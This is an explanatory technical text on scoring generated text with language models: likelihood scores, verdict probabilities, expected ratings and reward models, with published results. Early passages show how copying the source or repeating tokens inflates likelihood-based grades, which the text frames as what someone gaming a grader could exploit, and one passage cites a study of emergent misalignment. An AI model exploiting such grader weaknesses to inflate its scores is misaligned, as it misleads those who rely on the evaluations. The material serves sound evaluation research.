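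Conditioning on a source text doesn't stop a likelihood score from rewarding copying or repetition, though. He et al. took human-written summaries of 100 news articles and scored them with the version of BARTScore that measures how likely a summary is given the article. The summaries averaged −1.376. When they submitted the whole article as its own summary, the average rose to −0.368. Adding ten copies of each summary's last four tokens lowered the average to −1.486, as it should. But adding thirty copies raised it to −1.091, higher than for the original summaries, because each repetition is more predictable than the one before.

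These faults are artificial, and few summarizers return the entire article. He et al. also point out that BLEU passes all their translation tests, even though model-based graders agree with people better. The tests are better evidence of what someone gaming a grader could exploit than of how often the grader is wrong. However, a milder version of the copying problem occurs in ordinary use. Yuan et al. compared BARTScore's ranking of 24 summarizers with the human ranking and found that BARTScore was worse at distinguishing among systems that extract sentences from the article than among systems that write their own.

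### False statements in new words

A likelihood score that takes the source text into account can be very good at detecting false summaries. Yuan and colleagues used 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary. BARTScore, using a BART model trained on news summaries, scored the correct summary higher 83.6% of the time, compared with 83.9% for humans.

Results on QAGS, another dataset of human judgments of whether summaries are factually correct, depend on how much the summaries copy. Its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles mostly reuse the article's wording, while those from the XSum dataset mostly rephrase their source. The table shows Spearman correlations with the human judgments, as reported in *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023). UniEval is a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and its score is the probability of "yes".

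| Grader | CNN/Daily Mail (mostly copied) | XSum (mostly rephrased) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 0.418 | 0.083 |
| BARTScore | 0.680 | 0.159 |
| UniEval | 0.662 | 0.488 |
| G-Eval, prompting GPT-3.5 | 0.516 | 0.406 |
| G-Eval, prompting GPT-4 | 0.685 | 0.537 |

BARTScore matches GPT-4 on the copied summaries but is close to useless on the rephrased ones from XSum. XSum is harder for every grader, but GPT-4's correlation falls by about a fifth, while BARTScore's falls by three quarters. The BART model's extra training on CNN and Daily Mail summaries can't fully explain the gap, because Yuan and colleagues also tested BART without it and found Pearson correlations of 0.661 on the copied summaries and 0.009 on the rephrased ones.

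A likelier reason is that an altered fact stands out in a copied summary, where almost every other token is highly probable. In a rephrased summary, many accurate words are improbable too, so a false word is hard to distinguish from a good paraphrase by its probability. For example, "Drivers lose the Harbour Street crossing" is true, but "lose" and "crossing" aren't easy to predict from an article about a bridge closure.

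Without a source text, a likelihood score is even less likely to penalize a false statement. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns against using perplexity to measure factual accuracy, because a model can assign high probability to nonsense.

### Likelihood bias in prompted judges

Asking a model for a rating doesn't entirely remove the problem. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether prompted judges overrate probable text. They put the judge's and human ratings on the same scale and subtracted the human rating from the judge's for each text. They computed the Spearman correlation between this difference and the text's log probability. A positive correlation means the judge is too generous to probable texts, too harsh on improbable ones, or both.

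The correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 13B on sentences describing structured data, and 0.43 and 0.21 on corrections of grammatical errors. OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities for GPT-3.5, so the researchers used Llama 2's instead. For the descriptions, the bias was strongest on relevance (0.43 and 0.28) and on whether the sentence covered all the data (0.40 and 0.24). It was weaker on fluency (0.26 and 0.20), where a probable text is more likely to deserve its high rating.

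Text length may explain part of this apparent bias. Ohi and colleagues use the total log probability, which is higher for short texts. A short description that leaves out some of the data would count as probable, and a judge that missed the omission would look biased toward probable text.

To reduce the bias, they put eight of the most unfairly rated examples in the prompt, with their human ratings, instead of eight random ones. On the descriptions, GPT-3.5's bias fell only from 0.38 to 0.32, but its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.58. Llama 2's bias fell from 0.17 to 0.02, and its correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

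### Dividing by length and subtracting what is probable anyway

Dividing a likelihood score by the text's length removes the bias toward short texts, but it also favors copied text. When He and colleagues added up the log probabilities instead of averaging them, the human summary correctly scored higher (−83) than the copied article (−166). They don't recommend this as a fix, because it brings back the bias toward short texts.

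Another repair deals with bland and unusual wording. The evaluator measures how probable the text is with its context, then how probable it is without, and subtracts:

score = log p(text | context) − log p(text)

This quantity is called pointwise mutual information, and it measures how much more probable the context makes the text. Models give erratic estimates for a text with no context at all, so Holtzman and colleagues keep a short neutral phrase such as "the answer is:" in the second measurement. With invented probabilities for the bath question, the calculation looks like this:

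| Answer | Probability after the question | Probability after "the answer is:" | Log probabilities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool bath | 0.01 | 0.0005 | −4.61 − (−7.60) | 3.00 |
| Puddle | 0.02 | 0.01 | −3.91 − (−4.61) | 0.69 |

"Puddle" is the more probable answer, but the question only doubles its probability, while multiplying the probability of "whirlpool bath" by twenty. After the subtraction, "whirlpool bath" scores higher.

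Holtzman and colleagues tried several kinds of score on multiple-choice datasets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the largest GPT-3 model on four of them. The second column gives the percentage when the model chooses the most probable answer after the neutral phrase, without the question.

| Dataset | Without the question | Probability | Average per token | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
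| OpenBookQA | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Easy | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

No score is best on every dataset, and the second column may explain why. Random guessing would get 20% on CommonsenseQA and 25% on the others. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, the model does worse than chance without the question, so the correct answers tend to have the less common wording, and subtracting the score the wording gets without the question helps. On ARC Easy and HellaSwag, the model does better than chance without the question, so the wording alone carries some information about which answer is right, and subtraction removes it. The pattern is less clear on the other datasets.

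Researchers also disagree about how much competition between wordings matters. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that this competition can change an answer only if the unlisted wordings together have enough probability. Suppose the top two options have 0.50 and 0.30, and all the unlisted wordings together have 0.10. Even if the second option received all of that 0.10, it would reach only 0.40 and still lose. According to the paper, moving more probability onto the listed options doesn't always make the model more accurate.

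Subtraction causes another problem for longer texts. Li and colleagues found that it penalizes fluent replies as well as bland ones, so their chatbot sometimes selected ungrammatical sentences. They reduced the problem by applying the penalty only to the first few words. Subtraction doesn't help with copying either. A copied article is much more probable when the model is given the article than when it isn't, so its score rises.

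### Reversing the direction and adding a second model

A bland reply is easy to predict from a question, but the question is hard to predict from the reply. Nobody could work out from "I don't know" that someone had asked for a name. An evaluator can therefore measure the probability of the source given the text. By Bayes' theorem,

log p(source | text) = log p(text | source) − log p(text) + log p(source)

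The last term is the same for every text with the same source, so in theory this ranks the texts as subtraction does, but in practice the rankings differ because the probabilities come from separately trained models. Li and colleagues generated a long list of candidate replies to Twitter messages and reranked them using both directions. The number of different two-word sequences per generated word rose from 0.107 to 0.270, while subtraction reached 0.175.

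BARTScore can also measure how probable the text is given a reference, or how probable the reference is given the text. The tests by He and colleagues show which faults each direction catches. The last column shows results for a summary with thirty added copies of its final four tokens. A good grader would score both faulty versions below the human summary.

| Direction of BARTScore | Human summary | Whole article copied | Ending repeated |
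|---|---|---|---|
| Article to summary | −1.376 | −0.368 | −1.091 |
| Reference to summary | −2.718 | −3.022 | −1.451 |
| Summary to reference | −3.249 | −2.834 | −3.252 |

None of the three scoring directions catches both the copied article and the repeated ending. Scoring the summary given the reference catches the copied article, since most of the article isn't in the reference, but it strongly rewards repetition. Scoring the reference given the summary rewards copying, because the full article contains everything needed to predict the reference, and the repeated ending barely changes the score.

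Scoring a text with a second model mainly guards against a model's bias toward its own output. He and colleagues advise against scoring a text with the model that wrote it, and they used an unrelated model, OPT, as an outside check. But a second likelihood-based evaluator can share the first one's faults. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) describes a comparison in which the scores from two such evaluators agreed and a measure of word variety looked normal, yet the text was repetitive. A direct count of repeated phrases, which He and colleagues recommend reporting alongside perplexity, is simpler and doesn't depend on a model's probabilities.

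### Where perplexity agrees with people better than a prompt

Despite these faults, a plain likelihood score sometimes does better than a rating from the same model. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, compared the two on eight datasets with 34 quality criteria. They measured the perplexity of each text given only its task, and prompted models to rate the text from 1 to 5. One prompt mentioned only quality in general, another named the criterion, and a third included a full rubric defining the criterion and each rating.

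On criteria that concern how well a text presents its content, perplexity had an average Pearson correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, against 0.44 for prompting. Individual criteria varied widely:

| Criterion | Perplexity | Prompt naming the criterion | Prompt with full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.764 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Readability | 0.731 | 0.329 | 0.341 |
| Fluency | 0.430 | 0.314 | 0.312 |
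| Metacognition | 0.374 | 0.436 | 0.330 |
| Naturalness | 0.274 | 0.458 | 0.466 |
| Insightfulness | 0.266 | 0.444 | 0.339 |

Perplexity's large lead on readability and smaller lead on fluency would make sense if probability mostly reflects how smoothly a text reads. Perplexity did poorly as a measure of whether a dialogue reply used the facts provided. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, its correlation was 0.084, against 0.301 for the rubric prompt. It was also weak on step-by-step reasoning problems (0.159 against 0.392, averaged over models).

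The average of 0.51 probably overstates how well perplexity matches human ratings, because it includes a correlation of exactly 1.000 for harmlessness. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that this reflects training against harmful output, but a perfect correlation is implausible on any sizable sample. Across the seven content criteria listed separately, perplexity averages 0.55 and the prompt naming the criterion averages 0.49. Excluding harmlessness lowers these averages to 0.47 and 0.45, which removes most of perplexity's lead.

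The judges compared with perplexity were also fairly weak. Averaged over all criteria, perplexity scored higher than the best prompt for Mistral (0.324 to 0.311) but clearly lower for Llama 3 70B (0.295 to 0.367). The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 0.469, and the study has no perplexity figures for it. An evaluator who has only a small open model and wants to measure readability could reasonably use perplexity, but the study doesn't show that it can match a strong judge.

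### Scoring a known answer instead

The assumption is much safer when the scored text is a reference. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics because a program can check the result. In other subjects, a correct answer can take many forms, and a program that compares strings will reject some of them. Since 2025, several groups have instead used the probability of a known correct answer as the reward.

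The model first writes its reasoning and an answer. The software then replaces the answer with the reference and measures the probability the model assigns to the reference after that reasoning. Reasoning that makes the correct answer more probable gets a higher reward. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses this probability as the reward. If only one wording is correct, this reward equals the average the model would get from an exact-match check over many attempts, because it is the chance that the model would have written the reference itself.

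*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the reference's tokens instead of multiplying them, so that one unexpected word doesn't dominate. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but moves the average only from 0.537 to 0.550. As in the earlier context subtraction, *RLPR* also subtracts the score that the reference gets without any reasoning, so the reasoning gets little credit for an answer the model could have guessed without it.

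To test the reward, people marked eight responses to each of 100 questions as correct or incorrect. Yu and colleagues then measured how well each method separated the two using AUC, the chance that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one (0.5 is guessing). On the general questions, the probability reward reached about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for a model trained to check answers and 0.61 for a rule-based checker. On mathematics, where rules work well, the rule-based checker already reached 0.95. The test is small and includes only questions that had both correct and incorrect responses.

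The reward also worked in training. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks after training with it, compared with 52.6% for rule-based rewards and 52.0% for the trained checker. Replacing the average with a product cut the score on one benchmark, TheoremQA, from 55.4% to 33.5%. Taking logarithms is another way to avoid the product's instability, and *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the log probability of the reference as its reward. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared several variants and found that only log-probability rewards worked in every setting, with both short and long answers.

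A reference helps because every response to a question is scored on the same words, so the length and rarity of those words can't favor one response over another. The model doesn't write the scored text, so it can't raise its reward by making that text blander, more repetitive or closer to the source. And since the reference is known to be correct, a high probability can't reward a fluent falsehood in the scored text.

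A correct response may earn little if its wording differs from the reference, as when the reasoning leads to "bathtub" and the reference is "whirlpool bath". *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of likelihood-based rewards, reports that they still give too little credit to correct paraphrases, and that adding equivalent answers helped only slightly. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* found that when answers were long and had no simple check, the models wrote very little reasoning, and training mostly taught them to imitate the reference.

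## What changes when the model is asked for a verdict and the probability of the verdict is read?

Like a reference, a verdict has the same wording for every response, but it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer in advance. The evaluator puts the text in the prompt, asks a question about it and reads the probability of an answer such as "yes" or "4". This is a verdict probability, p("yes" | text, question), whereas a likelihood score is p(text | instruction). For the false summary of the bridge article, the two look like this:

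| | What the model receives | Words whose probability counts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | the article and a request for an accurate summary | "The Harbour Street bridge will close for good from March." |
| Verdict probability | the article, the summary and the question "Is this summary accurate?" | "yes" |

Unlike a likelihood score, a verdict probability changes with unusual wording only if the wording affects the model's answer. A true paraphrase can get a "yes" with a probability of 0.95 even if its words are hard to predict. The quality named in the prompt also has more influence on the score. The false summary is fluent, so a good judge should answer yes when asked about fluency and no when asked about accuracy, whereas changing one word of a GPTScore instruction barely changes the grade. Ohi and colleagues found that judges still score probable text somewhat higher, but the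 text's probability no longer enters the score directly.

### Turning verdict probabilities into a score

For a yes-or-no question, the usual score is

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.54 and "no" 0.06. The other 0.40 goes to words such as "The", which could begin a longer answer. The score is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90. Dividing by the sum removes the effect of the other words, which are not evidence about the summary's quality. JuStRank, a benchmark that compares prompted judges with reward models, includes this score as one way to get a number from a judge.

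For a rating scale, the evaluator can multiply each rating by its probability and add up the results:

expected rating = Σ s × p(s)

The expected rating is the sum of each rating s multiplied by its probability p(s). Suppose a judge rates two summaries from 1 to 5. For the first, it puts 60% on 3 and 40% on 4, which gives an expected rating of 3.4. For the second, it puts 60% on 3 and 40% on 2, which gives 2.6. If the judge output only its most probable rating, it would give both summaries a 3 and would not show the 0.8-point difference.

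### G-Eval and the SummEval comparison

G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses expected ratings. Its prompt describes the task and defines one quality, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The evaluator adds the line "Evaluation Steps:" and the model writes its own instructions, such as to identify the article's main points and check whether the summary presents them in a logical order. These steps become part of the prompt for every summary. The prompt ends with a form where the model fills in a number after "Coherence:".

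Liu and colleagues did not use this number directly because one rating, often 3, tends to dominate, and because models usually write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which leaves many texts tied.

OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for GPT-4 at the time, so the researchers had GPT-4 answer each prompt 20 times and used the share of answers with each rating as a rough estimate of that rating's probability. If the true split is 60% to 40% between neighbouring ratings, the average of 20 answers has a standard error of 0.11, so it can't reliably separate a 3.4 from a 3.3. A rating with a probability of 2% would be missing from about two thirds of such samples.

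The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings on SummEval, averaged over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. UniEval, the trained yes-or-no model, is built on T5, and the question determines which quality it grades.

| Grader | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.385 |
| GPTScore | 0.417 |
| UniEval | 0.474 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5, written rating | 0.346 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5, expected rating | 0.401 |
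| G-Eval with GPT-4, written rating | 0.502 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4, expected rating | 0.514 |

G-Eval with GPT-4 performed best, but this doesn't show that asking for a verdict is the better method, because the model changed along with the method. With GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), G-Eval fell slightly below GPTScore. A newer model doesn't explain GPTScore's lead, since Fu and colleagues tested it on nothing more recent than text-davinci-003. G-Eval moved ahead only with GPT-4, and nobody could run GPTScore on GPT-4 because its token probabilities weren't available.

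The largest gain, 0.113, came from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. Using expected ratings instead of written ones added 0.055 for GPT-3.5 but only 0.012 for GPT-4. The smaller gain for GPT-4 may be partly because its probabilities were roughly estimated from 20 answers. Having the model write its own evaluation steps added 0.014 for GPT-4.

For GPT-4, expected ratings had a lower Kendall correlation (0.418) than written ratings (0.446). Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties. Two summaries with the same whole-number rating count neither for nor against the judge, which can inflate the correlation for a judge that often repeats the same number.

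UniEval was well ahead of G-Eval with GPT-3.5, which shows that a small trained model can beat a much larger prompted one. The order reversed on Topical-Chat, a dialogue dataset, where G-Eval's average Spearman correlation was 0.585 using GPT-3.5 and 0.588 using GPT-4, while UniEval's was 0.417. Their Pearson correlations were close, however, at 0.574, 0.575 and 0.552 respectively. G-Eval with GPT-4 also rated GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones that people preferred, a fault that these correlations don't measure.

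### Expected ratings against the most probable rating

Later studies separate the effect of reading probabilities from the choice of model by scoring the same judge's output both ways. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports the broadest test. It used four judges on MT-Bench and RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. Both sets contain pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. A judge earned one point for scoring the better response higher and half a point for a tie. The expected rating was more accurate than the most probable rating in 92 of 120 comparisons.

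The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench when the judge rated each response separately from 1 to 9. In the last two columns, the judge wrote a short explanation before giving its rating.

| Judge | Most probable rating | Expected rating | Most probable, after explanation | Expected, after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
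| Mistral 7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 60.4 | 63.8 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 64.6 |

When the model gave no explanation, using expected ratings instead of the most probable ones added 4 to 10 points. Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable ratings tied on 17% of pairs, and the expected ratings picked the better response in 72% of those. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking ties should add about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points, and the actual gain was 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. An evaluator who only wants each system's average over hundreds of texts would probably gain less, because averages of that many whole-number ratings rarely tie.

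Having the judge write an explanation first removed much of the benefit, and for Prometheus nearly all of it. Once a judge has written that an answer contains a bug, a low rating follows almost automatically. The probabilities then show how certain the rating is given that one explanation, without accounting for others the judge might have written. With ratings rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings fell from 0.103 without an explanation to 0.039 with one. Averaging over many explanations might restore the spread, but the researchers didn't test this.

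Explanations did help small judges when they chose between two responses instead of rating them. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 74.2% with an explanation and 68.6% without one, using the probabilities in both cases. GPT-4o was more accurate without one (90.5% against 88.6%). The study used one prompt for each setting and judges from 2024 that wrote only short explanations, so it is weak evidence about newer models that reason at length before answering.

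Reading the probability also helps with yes-or-no verdicts. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (harder competition problems), then judge whether their own solutions were correct. They used AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, to measure how well each score separated correct from incorrect solutions. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the written verdict had an AUC of 0.58, and the probability-based yes/no score from the same judgment had an AUC of 0.87. Across all six combinations of model and dataset, using the probability raised AUC by 0.15 to 0.29.

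Although 68% to 96% of the scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, small differences between them still rank the solutions. A solution scored 0.998 ranks above one scored 0.991, whereas written verdicts of "yes" would leave the two tied. Gulati and Wunder use the scores only for ranking, so a score of 0.99 doesn't have to mean a 99% chance of being correct, and their results don't show that it does.

### Contradictions between a judge's own verdicts

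A judge may rate response X above response Y when it scores them separately, then choose Y when it compares them directly. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, counted such conflicts across 10,800 pairs of responses, including pairs that tied in either the scores or the comparison but not both. They compared their own method, which uses an expected rating on a 100-point scale, with written ratings and G-Eval's calculation, both on a 5-point scale. The table shows the percentage of pairs in conflict.

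| Judge | Written rating | G-Eval's calculation | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65 | 29.50 | 29.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73 | 25.31 | 23.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32 | 15.77 | 14.89 |
| GPT-4o | 27.95 | 23.18 | 22.60 |

Most of the improvement comes from using any kind of expected rating. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, G-Eval's calculation achieves 7.55 of the 8.43 points. Some of the improvement comes from having fewer ties. If two responses both get a 4, any comparison that names a winner conflicts with those ratings. Expected ratings almost never tie, and even breaking ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts.

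Accuracy improved less than consistency. On the 5-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer than the written rating to the human-verified score in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge, where 50% would mean no difference. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1 model was far less consistent than the ordinary version. It had conflicts on 58.75% of pairs with written ratings and still had them on 49.28% with TrustJudge. The researchers suspect that its training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge.

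Probabilities are especially useful when a judge compares two responses. Judges often favour whichever response comes first, so evaluators run each comparison in both orders. If the judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the written verdicts are A and then B, which cancel out. The average probability is 0.65, so A wins. When Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama 3.1 8B write an explanation and then choose between better, worse and equal, combining the written verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7% on RewardBench. Averaging the probabilities and then taking the most probable verdict gave 73.1%.

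*TrustJudge* applies the same idea to larger groups of responses. In these groups, a judge can contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or by calling A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. With GPT-4o as the judge, adding the probabilities from both orders reduced the share of four-response groups with such a contradiction from 11.70% to 2.83%.

### Choosing a rating scale

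Judges leave most of a finer rating scale unused, so it doesn't reliably prevent ties. When Wang, Zhang and Choi changed the scale from 9 points to 99, ties between GPT-4o's most probable ratings rose from 17% to 20% of pairs, and their accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24%, but its accuracy hardly changed.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had the same problem while studying how training on narrow bad advice makes a model misbehave more generally. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge rated answers from 0 to 100 but used only about ten values. Answers had to score below 30 to count as misaligned, so the misalignment rate mostly depended on how often the judge wrote one particular number. Nadaf's main measure is therefore a likelihood score, which compares the probabilities that the model under test gives to fixed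 misaligned and aligned answers.

The best rating scale varies with the judge and dataset. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested scales of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100 in 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each scale was the best in at least one. In most of the runs that allowed a comparison, the expected rating agreed with human judgments better than the most probable rating did.

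The researchers also used a separate set of human ratings to choose the scale and scoring rule for each of 24 combinations. The average Spearman correlation on new texts was 0.187, compared with 0.181 for always using expected ratings from 1 to 10 and 0.149 for expected ratings from 1 to 5. All these correlations are low, but an evaluator without human ratings to guide the choice would have lost little by using expected ratings from 1 to 10.

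An expected rating still discards some information, since a judge split evenly between 1 and 3 gets the same expected rating as one that is certain of a 2. *JudgeMoE* combines the full rating probabilities of six small judges, using human ratings to learn how much weight to give each judge on each text. On ten test conditions its average correlation was 0.383, compared with 0.304 when all judges had equal weight and 0.341 for the best single judge. Its lead over the best single judge wasn't statistically significant on those ten conditions, but across 16 conditions the lead averaged 0.039 and was significant.

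Most of the gain from using the probabilities came from the expected ratings. A version that received only the judges' most probable ratings reached 0.263. Adding their expected ratings raised this to 0.367, and adding further summaries of the probabilities, such as their spread, raised it only to 0.378.

### Errors in reading the probabilities

The software first has to find the token that contains the verdict. This is easy if the reply is a single number, but harder if the judge writes an explanation that mentions other numbers. Wang, Zhang and Choi looked for a fixed phrase such as "Rating A:" where the prompt required one. Otherwise they took the last position at which the possible ratings had a combined probability above 0.5. If no position qualified, they gave the response the lowest rating, so a formatting failure would look like a bad response. With open models that gave no explanation,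 they avoided the problem by starting the reply themselves so the next token had to be the rating.

Ratings with more than one digit can cause worse errors. Some models, including the Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, split numbers into single digits, so 85 becomes the tokens "8" and "5". Software that reads only the first token would record 85 as 8 and a perfect 100 as 1, so the best text could get the lowest grade. The probability of 85 is the probability of "8", times the probability that "5" comes next, times the probability that the number then ends. GPT-4o and Llama 3 keep numbers of up to three digits in one token, so code that works with one judge can give wrong scores with another without raising an error. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids the problem.

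Some of the probability may go to tokens that aren't ratings. Suppose a judge puts 0.5 on 4, 0.1 on 5 and 0.4 on words that could begin a sentence. Multiplying each rating by its probability and adding the results gives 2.5, although the only ratings with any probability are 4 and 5. Dividing by the total probability of the ratings, 0.6, is enough to correct this, and gives 4.17. *TrustJudge* criticizes G-Eval for omitting this step, but its own printed formula takes the exponential of each probability before dividing. Taken literally on a scale from 1 to 100, that formula would give a rating with probability 1 a weight of less than 3%, which pulls every score towards the middle.

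A verdict can also take several forms, such as "Yes", "yes" and "YES", and the software has to add up their probabilities. Searching for every token that begins with "no" risks counting other words. Gulati and Wunder found 765 matches in Gemma 3's vocabulary, including "not" and "November". In their tests, switching to exact matches changed the AUC by at most 0.0011, because a judge about to answer yes or no gives "November" almost no probability.

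Commercial interfaces that provide log probabilities usually limit them to the most probable tokens, often 20 at each position. This barely affects yes-or-no questions. When Gulati and Wunder imposed the limit on their open models, the AUC changed by less than 0.0001, and both answers were missing for at most 7 of 4,883 solutions. On a 100-point scale, the limit hides at least 80 of the ratings. These are the least probable ratings, but together they can shift the expected rating if the judge is very uncertain.

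### Reading correctness from inside the judge

A verdict probability compresses everything the judge has computed about a text into one number. Gulati and Wunder tested whether the judge's internal state contains more information than this number. They gave the judge the same prompt and, just before it wrote its verdict, recorded the outputs of its attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the input. They kept the 32 heads that best separated correct from incorrect solutions in the training data and trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict correctness from their outputs.

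They then asked how many errors a person would catch by reviewing only the 5% of solutions with the lowest scores. Gemma 3 got 80 of 1,319 school problems wrong. A reviewer would catch 21 of those errors by checking the 66 solutions with the lowest yes/no scores, and 39 by checking the 66 with the lowest probe scores. Using the probe caught a larger share of the errors in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points.

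The probe's gain can be small even when nearly every solution it selects is wrong. Llama 3.1 got about half of the MATH problems wrong, so reviewing 5% of its solutions could catch at most about 10% of the errors. The probe caught 10.1%, close to the maximum, and the yes/no score caught 8.0%.

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from thousands of solutions with known answers, while the yes/no score used none. Gulati and Wunder note that a fairer test would also train a model on the judge's outputs. They also can't tell whether the probe detects correctness or the judge's belief about it, since the two usually match.

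The probe was unreliable on problems unlike those it was trained on. When Gulati and Wunder trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of a probe trained on the test dataset, and the plain yes/no score beat the transferred probe in five of six cases. The models' numerical precision and the length limit for solutions also differed between the datasets, so the type of problem may not explain the whole drop. Gulati and Wunder recommend the yes/no score when an evaluator has no labelled answers from the intended task.

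## How does a reward model learn to score a text, and what does its number mean?

Most reward models are built for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. An evaluator can use the same reward model only to score text.

### From preferences to a number

Training data usually consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that someone preferred (the chosen response) and one that they didn't (the rejected response). OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on responses to about 33,000 prompts, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

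The developers then replace the last layer of a language model. This layer normally converts the model's internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, into a score for every token that could come next. The new layer, often called a reward head, converts the same list into one number. The model processes the prompt and the response together, and the reward head uses the internal state at the last token, which is computed from the whole text. Unlike GPTScore, a reward model doesn't calculate its score from the probabilities of the response's tokens.

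The reward head starts with arbitrary weights, so its first outputs mean nothing. Training gives them a meaning through the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

P(first preferred) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

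The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log sigmoid(score of chosen − score of rejected)

If the chosen response scores 2.1 and the rejected one 0.9, the difference is 1.2, the predicted preference is 77% and the loss is 0.26. Other differences give these results:

| Chosen minus rejected | Predicted preference for the chosen response | Loss |
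|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 77% | 0.26 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1.2 | 23% | 1.46 |

Each training step raises the chosen text's score relative to the rejected text's, in proportion to one minus the predicted preference. A pair in the last row therefore has more than three times the effect of a pair in the second row. Developers usually train on the data only once, because further passes tend to make the model memorize it.

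Of the two bridge summaries, A scored 2.1 and B, the false one, scored −0.4. The difference is 2.5, so the model predicts that people would prefer A about 92% of the time.

This percentage describes how consistently people prefer a response, not how much better it is. If seven out of ten people prefer one response, the loss is lowest at a score difference of 0.85, however strong their preference is. Two answers that differ only by a typo could get very different scores because nearly everyone picks the clean one. Some developers add information about the size of the difference in quality. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), those who built INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, had GPT-4o label how much better each chosen response was and weighted the pairs accordingly.

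The predicted percentages can also be wrong. Chess federations rate players with a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model, but each player plays many games. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that preference data has about as many responses as comparisons, so a typical response is compared only once or twice. The model has to base that response's score mostly on what it learned about other responses, and the paper warns that such scores are not well calibrated.

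### A score without a fixed zero

Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives 7.1 and 5.9. The difference is still 1.2, and so the predicted preference and the loss stay the same. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. If c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt x, then

(r(x, y₁) + c(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + c(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Two reward models whose scores differ only by a constant for each prompt fit the training data equally well, and they perform equally well on every test that compares responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". The loss doesn't determine whether a 2.1 on one prompt is better than a 1.5 on another, or whether zero is a reasonable pass mark.

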